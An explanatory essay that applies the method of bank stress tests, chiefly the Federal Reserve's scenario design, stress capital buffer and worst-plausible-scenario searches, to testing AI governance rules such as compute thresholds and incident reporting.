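# Stress-testing AI governance proposals against adversarially chosen future scenarios

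## What is being tested when a rule is stress-tested?

A stress test checks whether a bank, an institution or a rule still does its job under a specified bad scenario. The best-known examples are in banking. Every year the US Federal Reserve sets out a hypothetical recession and calculates how it would affect the country's largest banks. The practice goes back to a test it ran in 2009, during the financial crisis. The same method can apply to laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI). Their drafters have to guess how capable AI systems will become and how people will use them, and stress-testing a law or policy is a way to find out what happens to it if they guess wrong.

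When a recession overwhelms a bank, the losses show up in its accounts, but a law can fail while everyone obeys it. Suppose a law requires developers to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation for dangerous abilities and report the results to a government agency. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a small fraction of that computation, the agency will still receive every required report, but the reports won't cover the models it most needs to know about.

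### The five parts of a bank test

Any stress test has an object under test, a scenario, a model of how the scenario affects the object, a pass mark, and a consequence that follows from the result.

The American test examines a bank's capital, which regulators express as the ratio of common equity tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets. Common equity tier 1 capital is essentially the shareholders' own money in the bank. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's assets, each counted according to its riskiness. According to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), US Treasury securities count at 0%, most mortgages at 50% and most corporate loans at 100%. A bank with $100 billion of each therefore has $150 billion of risk-weighted assets. If its shareholders have $18 billion in it, its ratio is 12.0%.

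The scenario is a coherent hypothetical course of events, here a recession that the regulator calls the severely adverse scenario. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed that unemployment climbs to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. Twenty-one component models convert those figures into losses and revenues at each bank. Projected losses across the 32 banks came to nearly $708 billion, and the combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% before recovering to 12.7% by early 2028. Every bank stayed above the legal minimum of 4.5%.

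That result depends on the models as well as the recession. Loan losses were heavier in the 2026 test than the year before, yet capital fell less, mainly because the models projected the banks' strong recent interest income into the recession. The Levy Economics Institute objects that the test counts the income banks earn from high interest rates but largely misses the damage those rates do to the value of the banks' assets. The models can also break down. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve's proposal to reform the test, describes how hotel vacancies during the COVID-19 pandemic were so far outside past experience that the regulator had to adjust the models in the middle of a test to get sensible loss estimates for commercial property.

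The consequence is the stress capital buffer, the extra capital a large bank must hold because of its result. Before 2020 large banks had a fixed buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Now each bank has its own, with 2.5% as the floor. The formula is in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) and amounts to this:

$$\text{buffer} = \max\left(r_{0} - r_{\min} + d,\; 2.5\%\right)$$

Here $r_0$ is the bank's capital ratio at the start, and $r_{\min}$ is its lowest projected ratio in any quarter of the scenario. The term $d$ is the bank's total planned common-stock dividends for the fourth through seventh quarters of the projection, divided by its risk-weighted assets in the quarter when its ratio is lowest.

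The bank above starts at 12.0%, falls to 8.9% at its lowest point, and plans dividends worth 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is therefore 12.0 − 8.9 + 0.6 = 3.7%, which is above the floor. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 8.2%. The formula is designed this way so that if the bank entered the recession at exactly 8.2%, it could lose 3.1 points, pay its 0.6 points of dividends, and end at the 4.5% minimum. If the low point had been 10.6%, the sum would have been 2.0% and the floor would have applied.

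In the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), 31 banks have a buffer that depends on a test result, and 12 of them are exactly at the 2.5% floor. JPMorgan Chase is one of the 12, although a separate surcharge for banks of global importance raises its total requirement to 11.5%. At the other end, DB USA, the American holding company of Deutsche Bank, has a buffer of 11.5% and a total requirement of 16.0%. Banks that fall short of their requirement face limits on payouts to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

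A regulator can also run the test without applying its consequences. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted to freeze all buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models. The June 2026 test therefore did not change any bank's requirement.

### The same parts for a rule

Each part has a counterpart when the object is a law or policy.

| Part | US bank test | Test of an AI rule |
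|---|---|---|
| Object under test | A bank's capital | The rule, with its purpose |
| Scenario | The severely adverse scenario | A trajectory: a path AI capabilities and their deployment might take over several years |
| Model | Twenty-one component models of losses and revenues | A causal account of how the rule acts |
| Pass mark | The 4.5% minimum ratio | The purpose; the breakpoint is where the rule stops achieving it |
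| Consequence | The stress capital buffer | A revision of the rule |

The imagined reporting law is meant to ensure that the agency learns about dangerous models before their release. Its causal account is that the developer crosses the threshold, runs the tests, finds the dangerous ability and reports it, and the agency acts in time. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and building a dangerous model currently takes four times as many. (All these figures are for illustration.) If the computation needed falls threefold each year, it reaches the breakpoint, where it drops below the threshold, after ln 4 / ln 3 ≈ 1.26 years, or about fifteen months. If it falls tenfold each year, the breakpoint comes after about seven months. Legislators can compare either figure with the time they would need to amend the law, and can decide now to lower the threshold, add a second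 trigger, or let the agency update the number itself.

This calculation tests only one link in the causal chain. The others are harder to quantify because they depend on what developers and officials would do, and most have no equivalent of the loan data that the Federal Reserve uses to re-estimate its models each year. The causal account of a rule rests mostly on argument, and a tester who gets a link wrong will misplace the breakpoint.

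*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) is an example with all five parts. It collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and ran fifteen scenarios against each university's set. The scenarios were grouped into five families of three, with the AI doing more and the person less at each step within a family. In one family, an AI first helps a student privately during a lecture, then attends in the student's place, then represents the student in an appeal. Poudyal's causal account was a chain of six links. The documents had to cover the situation, give a named person the authority and criteria to decide it, agree with one another, lay out a procedure, protect the rights at stake and provide for review when circumstances change.

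A case failed if any one of the critical links broke, however strong the others were. In a capital ratio, by contrast, good interest income can make up for bad loans. The documents contained a complete answer in 16 of 25 cases at the first step, 4 at the second and none at the third.

The zero deserves some caution, because Poudyal scored every case alone and staff may well improvise workable answers where the documents run out. The more useful finding is that authority was the weak link in 50 of the 75 cases. In all 50, the documents named somebody responsible but did not give that person adequate criteria or process, so naming another committee would not have moved the breakpoint.

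### Forecasts, scenario planning and red-teaming

A stress test examines what would happen in a hypothetical scenario, without predicting that the scenario will occur. The 2026 bank test will not have been wrong if unemployment never comes near 10%. The Federal Reserve describes its projections as hypothetical estimates for an outcome "more adverse than expected". The tester can therefore choose a scenario for the damage it does. An adversarially chosen scenario is the plausible one that does the most damage to the thing under test. New Federal Reserve rules move slightly in this direction for banks with large trading businesses. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news article by 鲍 on the vote to adopt them, reports that each of these banks will face two hypothetical market shocks a year, and that the regulator will use the one that produces the larger loss.

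Scenario planning also uses invented futures. A group of officials or managers writes several contrasting ones and discusses how it would act in each. This prepares the group better, but there is no pass or fail. Policy wind-tunnelling is closer to a stress test because it tests a particular policy against the futures, but Poudyal points out that it usually happens in workshops, whose results are difficult to reproduce or to compare between institutions. Some AI policy researchers do something similar in writing, called scenario scrutiny. The practical difference between these methods and a stress test is whether the testers fix a pass mark before they see the result, as Poudyal did. Without one, a group that likes its policy can nearly always convince itself that the policy would work.

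Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses, for instance by trying to coax instructions for a weapon out of it. The search for the worst case is the same, but the object is the model, and a single danger can call for tests of three different objects. Take a model that is good at breaking into computer networks:

- To test the model, red-teamers try to get it to break in.
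- To test the firm, they suppose that thieves have copied the model or that a customer is misusing it, and check how quickly the firm would notice and what it could still shut off.
- To test the rule, they suppose that five firms in three countries have such models and that one has put its model online for anyone to download. Then they check which of the five the law covers, who would find out, and what that person could legally do.

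A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Every model on the market might pass its red-teaming while the law is useless because it doesn't cover the next developer. A model might also fail badly while the law works as its drafters intended, because its purpose was to reveal such failures before release.

The American bank test is a test of firms. The capital rule determines what follows from a firm's result, but the yearly exercise does not stress the rule itself. A note from the Levy Economics Institute comes close to doing so. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will base each bank's buffer on the average of its two latest tests, to keep requirements from swinging from year to year. The note applies this averaging rule to a scenario in which the projected falls in capital start growing again, and concludes that requirements would then rise more slowly than the risk. If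 the projected falls in three successive years were 2, 3 and 4 points, the average in the third year would be 3.5, half a point below that year's projected fall, even though no bank had done anything wrong.

### Five kinds of AI rule

Five kinds of rule are common in debates on AI governance, and each depends on conditions that a scenario can remove. A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it works as long as that number is a good indicator of danger. A published safety framework is a document stating which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A law that requires such a framework relies on the developer to write strict terms and keep to them when a competitor is ahead. Incident reporting obliges developers or users to tell an authority about serious failures, so somebody has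 to notice a failure and recognise it as serious. Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its systems cause, which requires a court that can trace the harm to the developer and a developer with enough money to pay. Emergency powers let a government restrict or halt an AI system in a crisis, but they work only if officials learn of the crisis in time and somebody can still switch the system off.

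## How do financial regulators choose a scenario that is severe but plausible?

Any of these rules would fail under some scenario, just as every bank would fail if all its borrowers defaulted on the same day. Nobody would act on that result. A test against a mild slowdown would be no more useful, because every bank would pass. Regulators therefore look for scenarios they call severe but plausible, meaning bad enough to reveal weakness and credible enough to justify making a bank hold more capital.

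The Federal Reserve has published its method for choosing a severe but plausible scenario since 2013. It revised the method in 2019, and in October 2025 it proposed a much more detailed version that included the reasoning for each step and the options it had rejected.

### From one recession to 28 variables

The Federal Reserve starts from US recessions since the Second World War, and its scenario must at least resemble one of them. Because recessions differ in cause and depth, it also writes a story each year about how the imagined recession unfolds. The story always follows the same outline, in which investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk, share prices collapse, and financial firms have to sell assets at fire-sale prices. Consumers then spend less, businesses cut jobs and cancel investments, and property prices fall. The slump spreads to the euro area, the United Kingdom, Japan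 and developing Asia.

In the scenario, unemployment insurance and ordinary interest-rate policy work as usual, but no government mounts a special rescue. This makes the scenario more severe, since governments intervened heavily in both 2008 and 2020. The resulting recession is most like that of 2007–09. The Federal Reserve chose this type because recessions that begin in financial markets are often steeper, deeper and longer than others.

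It first sets peak unemployment, which it regards as the best single indicator of bad economic conditions. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the obvious alternative, but how far it falls depends partly on how quickly the economy's capacity was growing beforehand.

A small model of the economy then calculates the paths of GDP, household income, inflation and the three-month interest rate using three textbook relationships. Okun's law links a rise in unemployment to a fall in output, the Phillips curve links it to lower inflation, and a Taylor rule gives the interest rate that a central bank would set in response.

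For most financial prices, the Federal Reserve uses guides instead of models. A guide is a numerical rule that sets one variable's starting value, its worst value, the quarter in which the worst comes and the path between them. Only unemployment and house prices had guides until the 2025 proposal, which added them for share prices, market volatility, commercial property, several interest rates and some foreign variables. The Federal Reserve could have modelled these too, but models of financial prices are particularly unreliable in a crisis, and each would add assumptions that the public would have to understand.

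The finished scenario has 28 variables, 16 for the United States and 12 for the rest of the world. It runs for 13 quarters even though the test projects capital for only nine, because the money a bank sets aside for bad loans in the ninth quarter depends on what happens in the next four.

The Federal Reserve next considers what it calls salient risks, dangers that stand out in the current economy. In 2024 it singled out the kinds of commercial property that remote work had left most exposed. It also cites the housing market of the early 2000s, when a guide based only on past prices might have failed because the national house-price index had rarely fallen. The 2025 proposal narrows this step by deleting a paragraph of the older policy on risks of uncertain significance. The Federal Reserve accepts that this will weaken its ability to test for "emerging and untested risks". This is a loss,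 because the significance of a new danger is nearly always uncertain at first.

Banks with large trading businesses also face the global market shock, a sudden set of moves in the prices of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. The Federal Reserve makes them count the whole loss in the first quarter because markets can break down at any time and an early loss reduces a bank's capital in every later quarter. Eight of the 32 banks in the 2026 test faced the shock. Those eight and two banks with large custody businesses also had to assume that their biggest trading counterparty defaulted. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the proposed reform would cut the number of separate prices and rates in the shock from over 20,000 to about 2,300.

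### Severity, credibility and the cycle

The Federal Reserve names three principles for choosing a scenario's numbers. The scenario must be severe enough to expose losses in good times as well as bad. It must be credible, by which the Federal Reserve mostly means that investors and the public believe it is hard enough. And it must not add to procyclicality, the tendency of a rule to loosen in good times and tighten in bad ones. Banks already lend less in slumps, and a test that demanded more capital then would push them to cut lending further.

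The unemployment guide has to satisfy all three. Unemployment rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters. If that would leave it below 10%, it normally goes to 10% instead:

$$u_{\text{peak}} = \max\left(u_{0} + \Delta,\; 10\%\right), \qquad 3 \le \Delta \le 5$$

Here $u_0$ is the starting unemployment rate and $\Delta$ is the rise that the Federal Reserve picks, typically about 4 percentage points. The Fed rejected two simpler rules, one that always raises unemployment to the same level and one that always raises it by the same amount. The table compares these rules with the guide for starting rates of 4.5%, as in the 2026 test, and 9%, as in an economy already in a slump.

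| Starting rate | Always to 10% | Always up 4 points | The guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 10% (up 5.5) | 8.5% (up 4) | 10% (up 5.5) |
| 9% | 10% (up 1) | 13% (up 4) | 12–14% (up 3 to 5) |

If unemployment is already 9% in a slump, a scenario that fixes it at 10% adds only one point, which is neither severe nor credible. A fixed rise of 4 points would make the test easiest in a boom, when banks tend to take on risk, and hardest in a slump. Under the Federal Reserve's guide, the rise is larger when times are good. When times are bad, it is still at least 3 points, and the Federal Reserve can choose the low end of the range if the slump has already made banks cautious.

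The Federal Reserve learned the need for a margin from its first test. The 2009 scenario had unemployment peaking at 8.9%, well above the level in most post-war recessions. The actual rate reached 8.5% by March of that year and 10% in October. Unemployment had averaged 6.9% in the last quarter of 2008, so today's guide would have given a peak between 10% and 11.9%, enough to cover what happened. This is weak evidence for the guide, though, because the Federal Reserve used the 2007–09 recession, among others, to set its ranges.

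### The guides for share prices and volatility

The guide for share prices is a fall of about 50%, which the Federal Reserve adjusts by up to 10 percentage points for the past year's gains or losses. The fall can range from about 40% after a bad year to about 60% after a very good one, because prices that have just risen quickly have further to fall and a market that is already down has taken part of the loss.

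The adjustment makes the scenario less procyclical. If a share index stood at 100 a year ago and has since climbed to 120, applying the full 10 points makes the scenario's fall 60%. If the index has instead dropped to 80, the fall is 40%. Both end at 48. With a flat 50% fall they would end at 60 and 40, so the scenario would leave shares cheapest when the market was already weak. The central figure of 50% is close to the loss of about 57% in the S&P 500 index of large American companies between October 2007 and March 2009.

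The other guide covers the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing over the coming month, calculated from option prices. In the scenario, the VIX rises to between 65 and 75, or by 10 points if that takes it higher. The 10-point minimum matters only when the VIX is already very high. In early 2020 the VIX reached about 83, so a scenario the Federal Reserve wrote then would have had a peak of 93. Without the minimum, the scenario's peak would have been lower than the VIX's actual level at the time.

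The ordinary VIX range of 65 to 75 represents a very bad crisis, though the index closed above 80 in both November 2008 and March 2020. The Federal Reserve describes the bottom of its ranges as "the least amount of stress that would be deemed credible" and the top as the most severe values that are still plausible.

### What the Federal Reserve turned down

One option the Federal Reserve rejected was a probabilistic approach. The Fed would forecast the economy with a large model, estimate how uncertain the forecast was, and then take an outcome from the bad tail, perhaps one with a 5% or 1% chance. This would give "plausible" an exact meaning, but it has practical problems. Somebody has to choose between 5% and 1%, the estimate of the tail depends on the model, and people find it hard to discuss a recession in terms of its distance from a forecast. A scenario of fixed probability also might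 not contain a recession, whereas the chosen method guarantees one.

The Federal Reserve also considered giving each guide a single value instead of a range. A value at the severe end would be cautious and perfectly predictable, but the regulator could no longer respond to changes in risk. A value in the middle might seem too mild when risks were building up and still be too harsh in a slump. Wider ranges would solve that problem but make the scenario less predictable. The Federal Reserve decided against them because banks use the scenario to plan their capital.

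That preference is open to dispute. The Federal Reserve concedes that a more predictable scenario may let banks rearrange their portfolios to lower their requirements without reducing their risk. It expects the scenario's severity to catch this, but doesn't estimate how much banks would do it.

The board adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The guides seem to be unchanged, since 鲍 describes the final rules as largely the same as the proposals and mentions no change to the guides' figures. However, Campbell had reported earlier that month, in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, that public comments had led to two new provisions. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their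 overall level. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the test.

### The 2026 scenario and its five comments

The Federal Reserve had already followed the proposed guides for the 2026 test. In its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), unemployment rises from 4.5% at the end of 2025 to a peak of 10% in the third quarter of 2027. This 5.5-point rise is larger than the usual 3 to 5 points because the 10% floor applies. Share prices fall 58%, near the severe end of the range, in only three quarters. The VIX peaks at 72. The extra interest that investors demand on medium-grade corporate bonds over ten-year Treasury bonds rises from 1 percentage point to 5.7.

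The severe scenario can be compared with a second one, the baseline, which follows the average of private forecasts. In the baseline, unemployment drifts down to 4.2% and share prices rise by 4 to 5% a year.

For the first time, the Federal Reserve asked for public comment on its scenarios before making them final, and it received five comments. According to its *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026), nobody asked for a fundamentally different type of scenario. One commenter called the severely adverse scenario and the market shock overly severe and implausible given the state of the markets. A commenter also complained that they could not reproduce the figures for GDP, inflation and other variables from the published description of the model.

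The comments changed little. The Federal Reserve kept the scenario's story and severity, and updated the paths mainly because newer economic data had moved the starting values. Its two substantive revisions were to the market shock. It softened the fall in agency pass-through securities (mortgage-backed bonds guaranteed by a government-linked agency) and reduced the shocks to certain commodities. The Federal Reserve (2026) explained that it wanted similar holdings to suffer similar shocks and the overall result to be more plausible. After only one year and five comments, it is too early to know whether consultation will make later scenarios milder.

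### What "plausible" rests on

In each of these steps, the Federal Reserve judges what is plausible from past events. It can defend a peak unemployment rate of 10% because unemployment has, on average, peaked there in severe recessions, and a rise of 3 to 5 percentage points because unemployment has usually risen that much in them. This is unusually strong evidence for a hypothetical event, and it allows a regulator to justify a costly requirement to a bank that objects.

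The Federal Reserve counts five severe recessions in the unemployment record, but the range of 3 to 5 points fits only four of them. The exception is the COVID-19 recession of 2020, when the rate rose to nearly 15%. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that it might have to go outside its ranges if it wrote a scenario in conditions like those of early 2009 or early 2020.

Regulators also have to decide which past recessions to copy. The severe recessions behind the unemployment guide include those in which unemployment reached 8% in 1975 and 11% in 1982. Both came with high inflation and, for much of their course, high interest rates. The Federal Reserve's annual scenario is closer to 2007–09, when inflation and interest rates fell. The Levy Economics Institute objects that this leaves out a recession in which rates stay high. If a jump in costs, such as an oil shock, caused the recession, inflation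 could persist while unemployment rose, and the central bank might refuse to cut rates. Borrowers would then default while depositors left for better returns elsewhere, and a bank might have to sell bonds at a loss to pay them. In the Federal Reserve's small model, by contrast, the Phillips curve and the Taylor rule mean that higher unemployment lowers inflation and then interest rates. The objection is strong because the kind of recession left out has already happened twice.

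The scenario's story also affects how much a given recession reduces banks' capital. Unemployment peaked at 10% in both the 2024 and 2026 scenarios, but the Levy Economics Institute calculates that the projected fall in banks' capital ratios shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.6, again mainly because of high interest income.

### Britain and Europe

The Bank of England is more open about using its stress test to counter the economic cycle. Under the approach it published in 2015, its main scenario becomes harsher when its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judges that risks are building up, and milder when they recede. This countercyclical severity leads banks to build up capital in a boom and lets them draw on it in a slump. The Federal Reserve says it aims for a test that neither offsets the cycle nor magnifies it. In practice the two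 approaches differ less than these descriptions suggest, because the Fed's 10% floor and its adjustment for share prices also produce larger shocks after good years.

The two regulators differ more in the kind of recession they describe. In the Bank of England's 2025 test, unemployment rises to 8.5% while inflation pushes the Bank's interest rate up to 8%. The Levy Economics Institute finds that the American scenario lacks this kind of recession. The British example shows that a regulator can include one in a test that has consequences for banks.

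In the European Union, the European Systemic Risk Board, a body of central bankers and supervisors, writes the adverse scenario, and the European Banking Authority coordinates the test every two years. The Board starts from a list of the main current threats to the financial system. It sets most variables as deviations from a baseline forecast for each country, so a country with a good forecast can end up with a fairly mild adverse scenario. Banks calculate their own losses under common rules, and supervisors challenge the results. The Federal Reserve notes that after the 2018 test, critics complained that the assumptions were milder than the conditions of 2007–09.

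### Exploratory scenarios

For some dangers, regulators have no past recession to take numbers from. The Bank of England uses exploratory scenarios for these, to learn how a threat would work rather than to decide whether a bank passes. Its first, in 2017, assumed seven years of weak growth and very low interest rates, which would slowly reduce bank profits without a crash. In 2021 it gave banks and insurers three thirty-year scenarios for climate change and climate policy. A later exercise also included pension funds and hedge funds, to test whether firms' individually sensible reactions to a market shock would together make it worse.

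In 2024 the Federal Reserve ran a similar exploratory analysis, which included a severe global recession with persistent inflation, rising interest rates and depositors who demanded higher returns. It published only combined results and did not change any bank's capital requirement.

Regulators show that restraint because a thirty-year climate path rests on models and judgement, and a bank could fairly dispute any capital requirement based on it. When a regulator can point to 1982 or 2009, a bank that must hold more capital has little ground for calling the scenario invented. An exploratory scenario therefore lets the regulator consider a wider range of futures, but leaves it less power to act on the results. AI capabilities have a short record and no completed cycles, so a test of an AI rule is closer to the climate exercise than to the yearly recession scenario.

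## Can the worst plausible scenario be calculated?

Each year the Federal Reserve writes one severe recession scenario and tests every large bank against it. An equally plausible scenario might harm a particular bank far more, and the test would not show it. Pritsker (2017) observed in *Choosing Stress Scenarios for Systemic Risk Through Dimension Reduction* that existing methods ensure banks have enough capital for the tested scenarios but leave it unclear how they would cope with other plausible ones.

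A regulator can search for the worst plausible scenario instead of writing one. It sets a limit on how implausible a scenario may be, and a computer looks for the scenario within that limit that causes a bank the largest loss. This defines the adversarially chosen scenario exactly, provided the regulator can measure plausibility and has a formula for the bank's losses.

### Distance from normal conditions

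Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, measure plausibility as a distance from expected conditions:

$$d(r) = \sqrt{(r-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(r-\mu)}$$

Here $r$ lists the values of the risk factors that drive losses, such as unemployment or exchange rates, and $\mu$ lists their expected values. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each factor has varied and how far the factors have moved together. Statisticians call $d$ the Mahalanobis distance. With one factor, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, a combination counts as closer to the average if its parts usually occur together, so high unemployment with falling house prices is closer than high unemployment with a housing boom.

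If $L(r)$ is the bank's loss and $k$ the distance limit, the worst plausible scenario is the solution to

$$\max_{r}\; L(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(r) \le k$$

Suppose a bank loses \$3 billion for each standard deviation by which unemployment rises above its expected level, and \$4 billion for each standard deviation by which house prices fall below theirs. The correlation between the two movements is 0.5, and the limit is 2. Someone choosing a scenario by hand might raise unemployment by two standard deviations and keep house prices at their expected level. The table compares that choice with two others.

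| Scenario | Rise in unemployment | Fall in house prices | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment alone | 2 | 0 | 2.31 | \$6 billion |
| House prices follow unemployment | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | \$10 billion |
| Worst within the limit | 1.64 | 1.81 | 2.00 | \$12.2 billion |

The hand-picked scenario costs the bank half as much as the worst one, and it is outside the limit because unemployment rarely rises that far while house prices don't change. The middle row corrects this using a result from Breuer and colleagues. They proved that a tester who fixes only some factors gets the most plausible scenario by setting the others to their expected values given the fixed ones. With a correlation of 0.5, house prices are expected to fall one unit when unemployment rises two units.

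When losses simply add up, as they do here, a formula replaces the search. The worst loss is the limit times the standard deviation of the bank's losses:

$$2 \times \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 3 \times 4} = 2 \times 6.08 \approx 12.2$$

A second bank might have bet against housing and gain \$4 billion for each unit that house prices fall. It would make \$2.3 billion in the first bank's worst scenario. It would lose \$7.2 billion in its own worst scenario, a small rise in unemployment (0.55 units) during a housing boom (1.39 units). A regulator that gave both banks the same scenario would have to test at least one of them on something milder than its worst case.

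If the limit is set as a probability, such as the likeliest 95% of outcomes, the worst loss depends on how many factors the tester lists, a problem that a fixed distance avoids. If the two factors follow a bell curve, the 95% region extends to a distance of 2.45, and the first bank's worst loss is \$14.9 billion. With a third factor that has no effect on the bank, the region must extend to 2.80 to hold the same 95%, which raises the worst loss to \$17.0 billion. Breuer and colleagues describe two risk managers who test the same bond portfolio, one with 150 factors and the other with 310. The manager with the longer list finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large.

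### What the search found in a loan portfolio

Breuer and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary €1 million of loans to 100 borrowers, lent in euros in one version and in Swiss francs in another. The expected profit was about €16,000. Their hand-picked scenario was a 3% fall in GDP, at a distance of 5.42. For the riskier borrowers with franc loans, it cut the expected profit by only about €50, while the worst scenario at the same distance turned the profit into a loss of about €98,000. That drop was about 11% of the money lent, more than the 8% the bank had to hold as capital against the loans.

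The danger came from the exchange rate, because the borrowers owed francs. A stronger franc made their debts larger in euros, and more of them defaulted. The search added little for the euro loans, where expected profit was €14,249 in the GDP scenario and €13,291 in the worst one. The method is most useful when the danger lies in a factor that the person choosing scenarios by hand did not think of.

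The search also shows how much of the loss each factor causes on its own. With the limit at 4, the exchange rate alone accounted for 65% of the worst loss on the riskier franc loans, and GDP and interest rates for less than 1% each. The remaining third arose only because the factors moved together, so a regulator that tests each risk separately and adds up the results would miss it.

A later version of the method searches over probabilities. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, treat a scenario as a whole probability distribution, and they measure its distance from the normal distribution of outcomes by relative entropy:

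$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The $p_i$ are the normal probabilities of the possible outcomes and the $q_i$ are the altered ones. If nothing changes, $D$ is zero. Suppose a recession normally has a 10% chance and would cost a bank \$100 million, so the expected loss is \$10 million. Raising the chance to 30% gives $D = 0.3 \ln 3 + 0.7 \ln(0.7/0.9) \approx 0.15$. A tester who allows that much change could at most triple the expected loss. In general, the worst distribution multiplies each outcome's normal probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the loss.

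The distance method requires the factors to have an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the bell curve. Relative entropy also works with other distributions. For the first bank above, with bell-curve factors, a relative-entropy limit of 2 gives the same result, a distribution centred on the worst scenario in the table, with an expected loss of \$12.2 billion.

### Working back from failure

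A reverse stress test instead fixes the loss at which the bank fails and looks for the scenario closest to normal conditions that causes it. If the first bank fails at a loss of \$10 billion, that scenario is a 1.35-unit rise in unemployment with a 1.49-unit fall in house prices, at a distance of 1.64. If losses follow a bell curve, the chance of losing at least that much is about 5%. The scenario in the table's middle row also causes a \$10 billion loss, but it is further from normal conditions, so a regulator who knew only that one would think the bank safer than it is.

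Real losses do not follow such a neat formula, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle this. In *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, Glasserman, Kang and Kang estimate average market conditions given a large loss, then scale the result to find the most likely conditions that would cause one. The scaling depends on how often extreme moves occur. *Reverse sensitivity testing* instead fixes an increase in risk, finds the smallest change in probabilities (measured by relative entropy) that produces it, and identifies which factors had to change most.

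Bank supervisors have used a looser form. In the European Central Bank's (ECB) *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), 110 of the large banks that the ECB directly supervises each had to design a geopolitical scenario that would lower its common equity tier 1 ratio by at least 3 percentage points. The ECB based that figure on past capital losses. In years when an EU country's banking sector lost capital, the median fall was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. Banks could not assume any government rescue beyond measures already approved.

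Their scenarios included wars, sanctions, political instability and cuts in energy supply, and about a quarter named a conflict in the Middle East. The results show how differently banks think they would lose money, but not how close any bank is to trouble, because the ECB had asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, which need not be the most likely. Some banks needed far larger shocks than others to lose the same 3 points. The ECB notes that these banks may be low-risk, or their models may respond too weakly to bad news. The test alone cannot show which explanation is right, and some models gave odd results, such as loan losses that fell when they should have risen.

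The exercise also asked what each bank would do in its scenario. Many plans were reasonable for one bank acting alone, but 40% of the banks planned to sell portfolios or other assets. In a general crisis, they would all be looking for buyers at once. A scenario designed by a single bank tends to leave out the behaviour of the others. The ECB did not change its capital guidance because of the results, though weaknesses in a bank's risk management could still affect its requirements.

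### Scenarios as questions

Every search so far assumes that the regulator knows how the bank would lose money. In the two-factor example, it knew the figures 3 and 4. Suppose it wrongly believes that the bank loses \$3 billion per unit of unemployment and nothing from house prices. Its search would pick the table's middle scenario and predict a loss of \$6 billion, but the bank would report \$10 billion. The regulator would learn that it had misjudged the bank but not where, because a loss of \$5 billion per unit of unemployment would explain the report as well as the true exposure to house prices.

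*Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2025) models a regulator that does not know banks' exposures. The regulator asks banks about a scenario, studies their answers, and then decides which risks to make them reduce. In this model, the best scenario is the one that most improves that decision, which may not be the one with the largest loss.

The mathematics uses a Kalman filter, a method for updating an estimate from imprecise measurements, in which each step is a weighted average. Suppose the regulator thinks that a bank loses \$2 billion for every 10% fall in house prices, give or take \$1 billion. It asks the bank about a 30% fall, expecting a loss of \$6 billion, and the bank reports \$9 billion, or \$3 billion per 10%. Banks' models are imperfect, so the report might be off by \$3 billion, or \$1 billion per 10%. The report is as uncertain as the regulator's own estimate,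 so the regulator moves halfway, to \$2.5 billion per 10%, and its uncertainty shrinks to about \$0.7 billion.

How much weight to give the report depends on the scenario. A mild scenario produces a small loss that is hard to distinguish from errors in the bank's model. An extreme scenario produces a large loss, but the bank is guessing about conditions in which its models have never been tested. The errors below are invented for illustration.

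| Fall in house prices | Error in the bank's reported loss | Error per 10% fall | Weight on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | \$2 billion | \$2 billion | 20% |
| 30% | \$3 billion | \$1 billion | 50% |
| 50% | \$10 billion | \$2 billion | 20% |

A regulator that wants to learn should therefore ask about the 30% fall, even though the 50% fall would do more damage. Likewise, no case passed the hardest step in Poudyal's test of university AI rules, so only the easier steps could distinguish one university from another.

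What the regulator can do afterwards also matters. It could order every bank to cut every risk, which requires little information but disrupts a lot of harmless lending. The more disruptive such orders are, the more the regulator gains from first finding out which risks are excessive, but only up to a point. In slides from 2020, Parlatore and Philippon report that the weight a factor deserves does not rise steadily with how disruptive it is to act on it. This makes sense because a regulator that always found acting too disruptive would have no use for the answer. A factor deserves more weight if the regulator is very unsure about it, or if exposures to it are correlated across banks, because each bank's answer is then evidence about the others.

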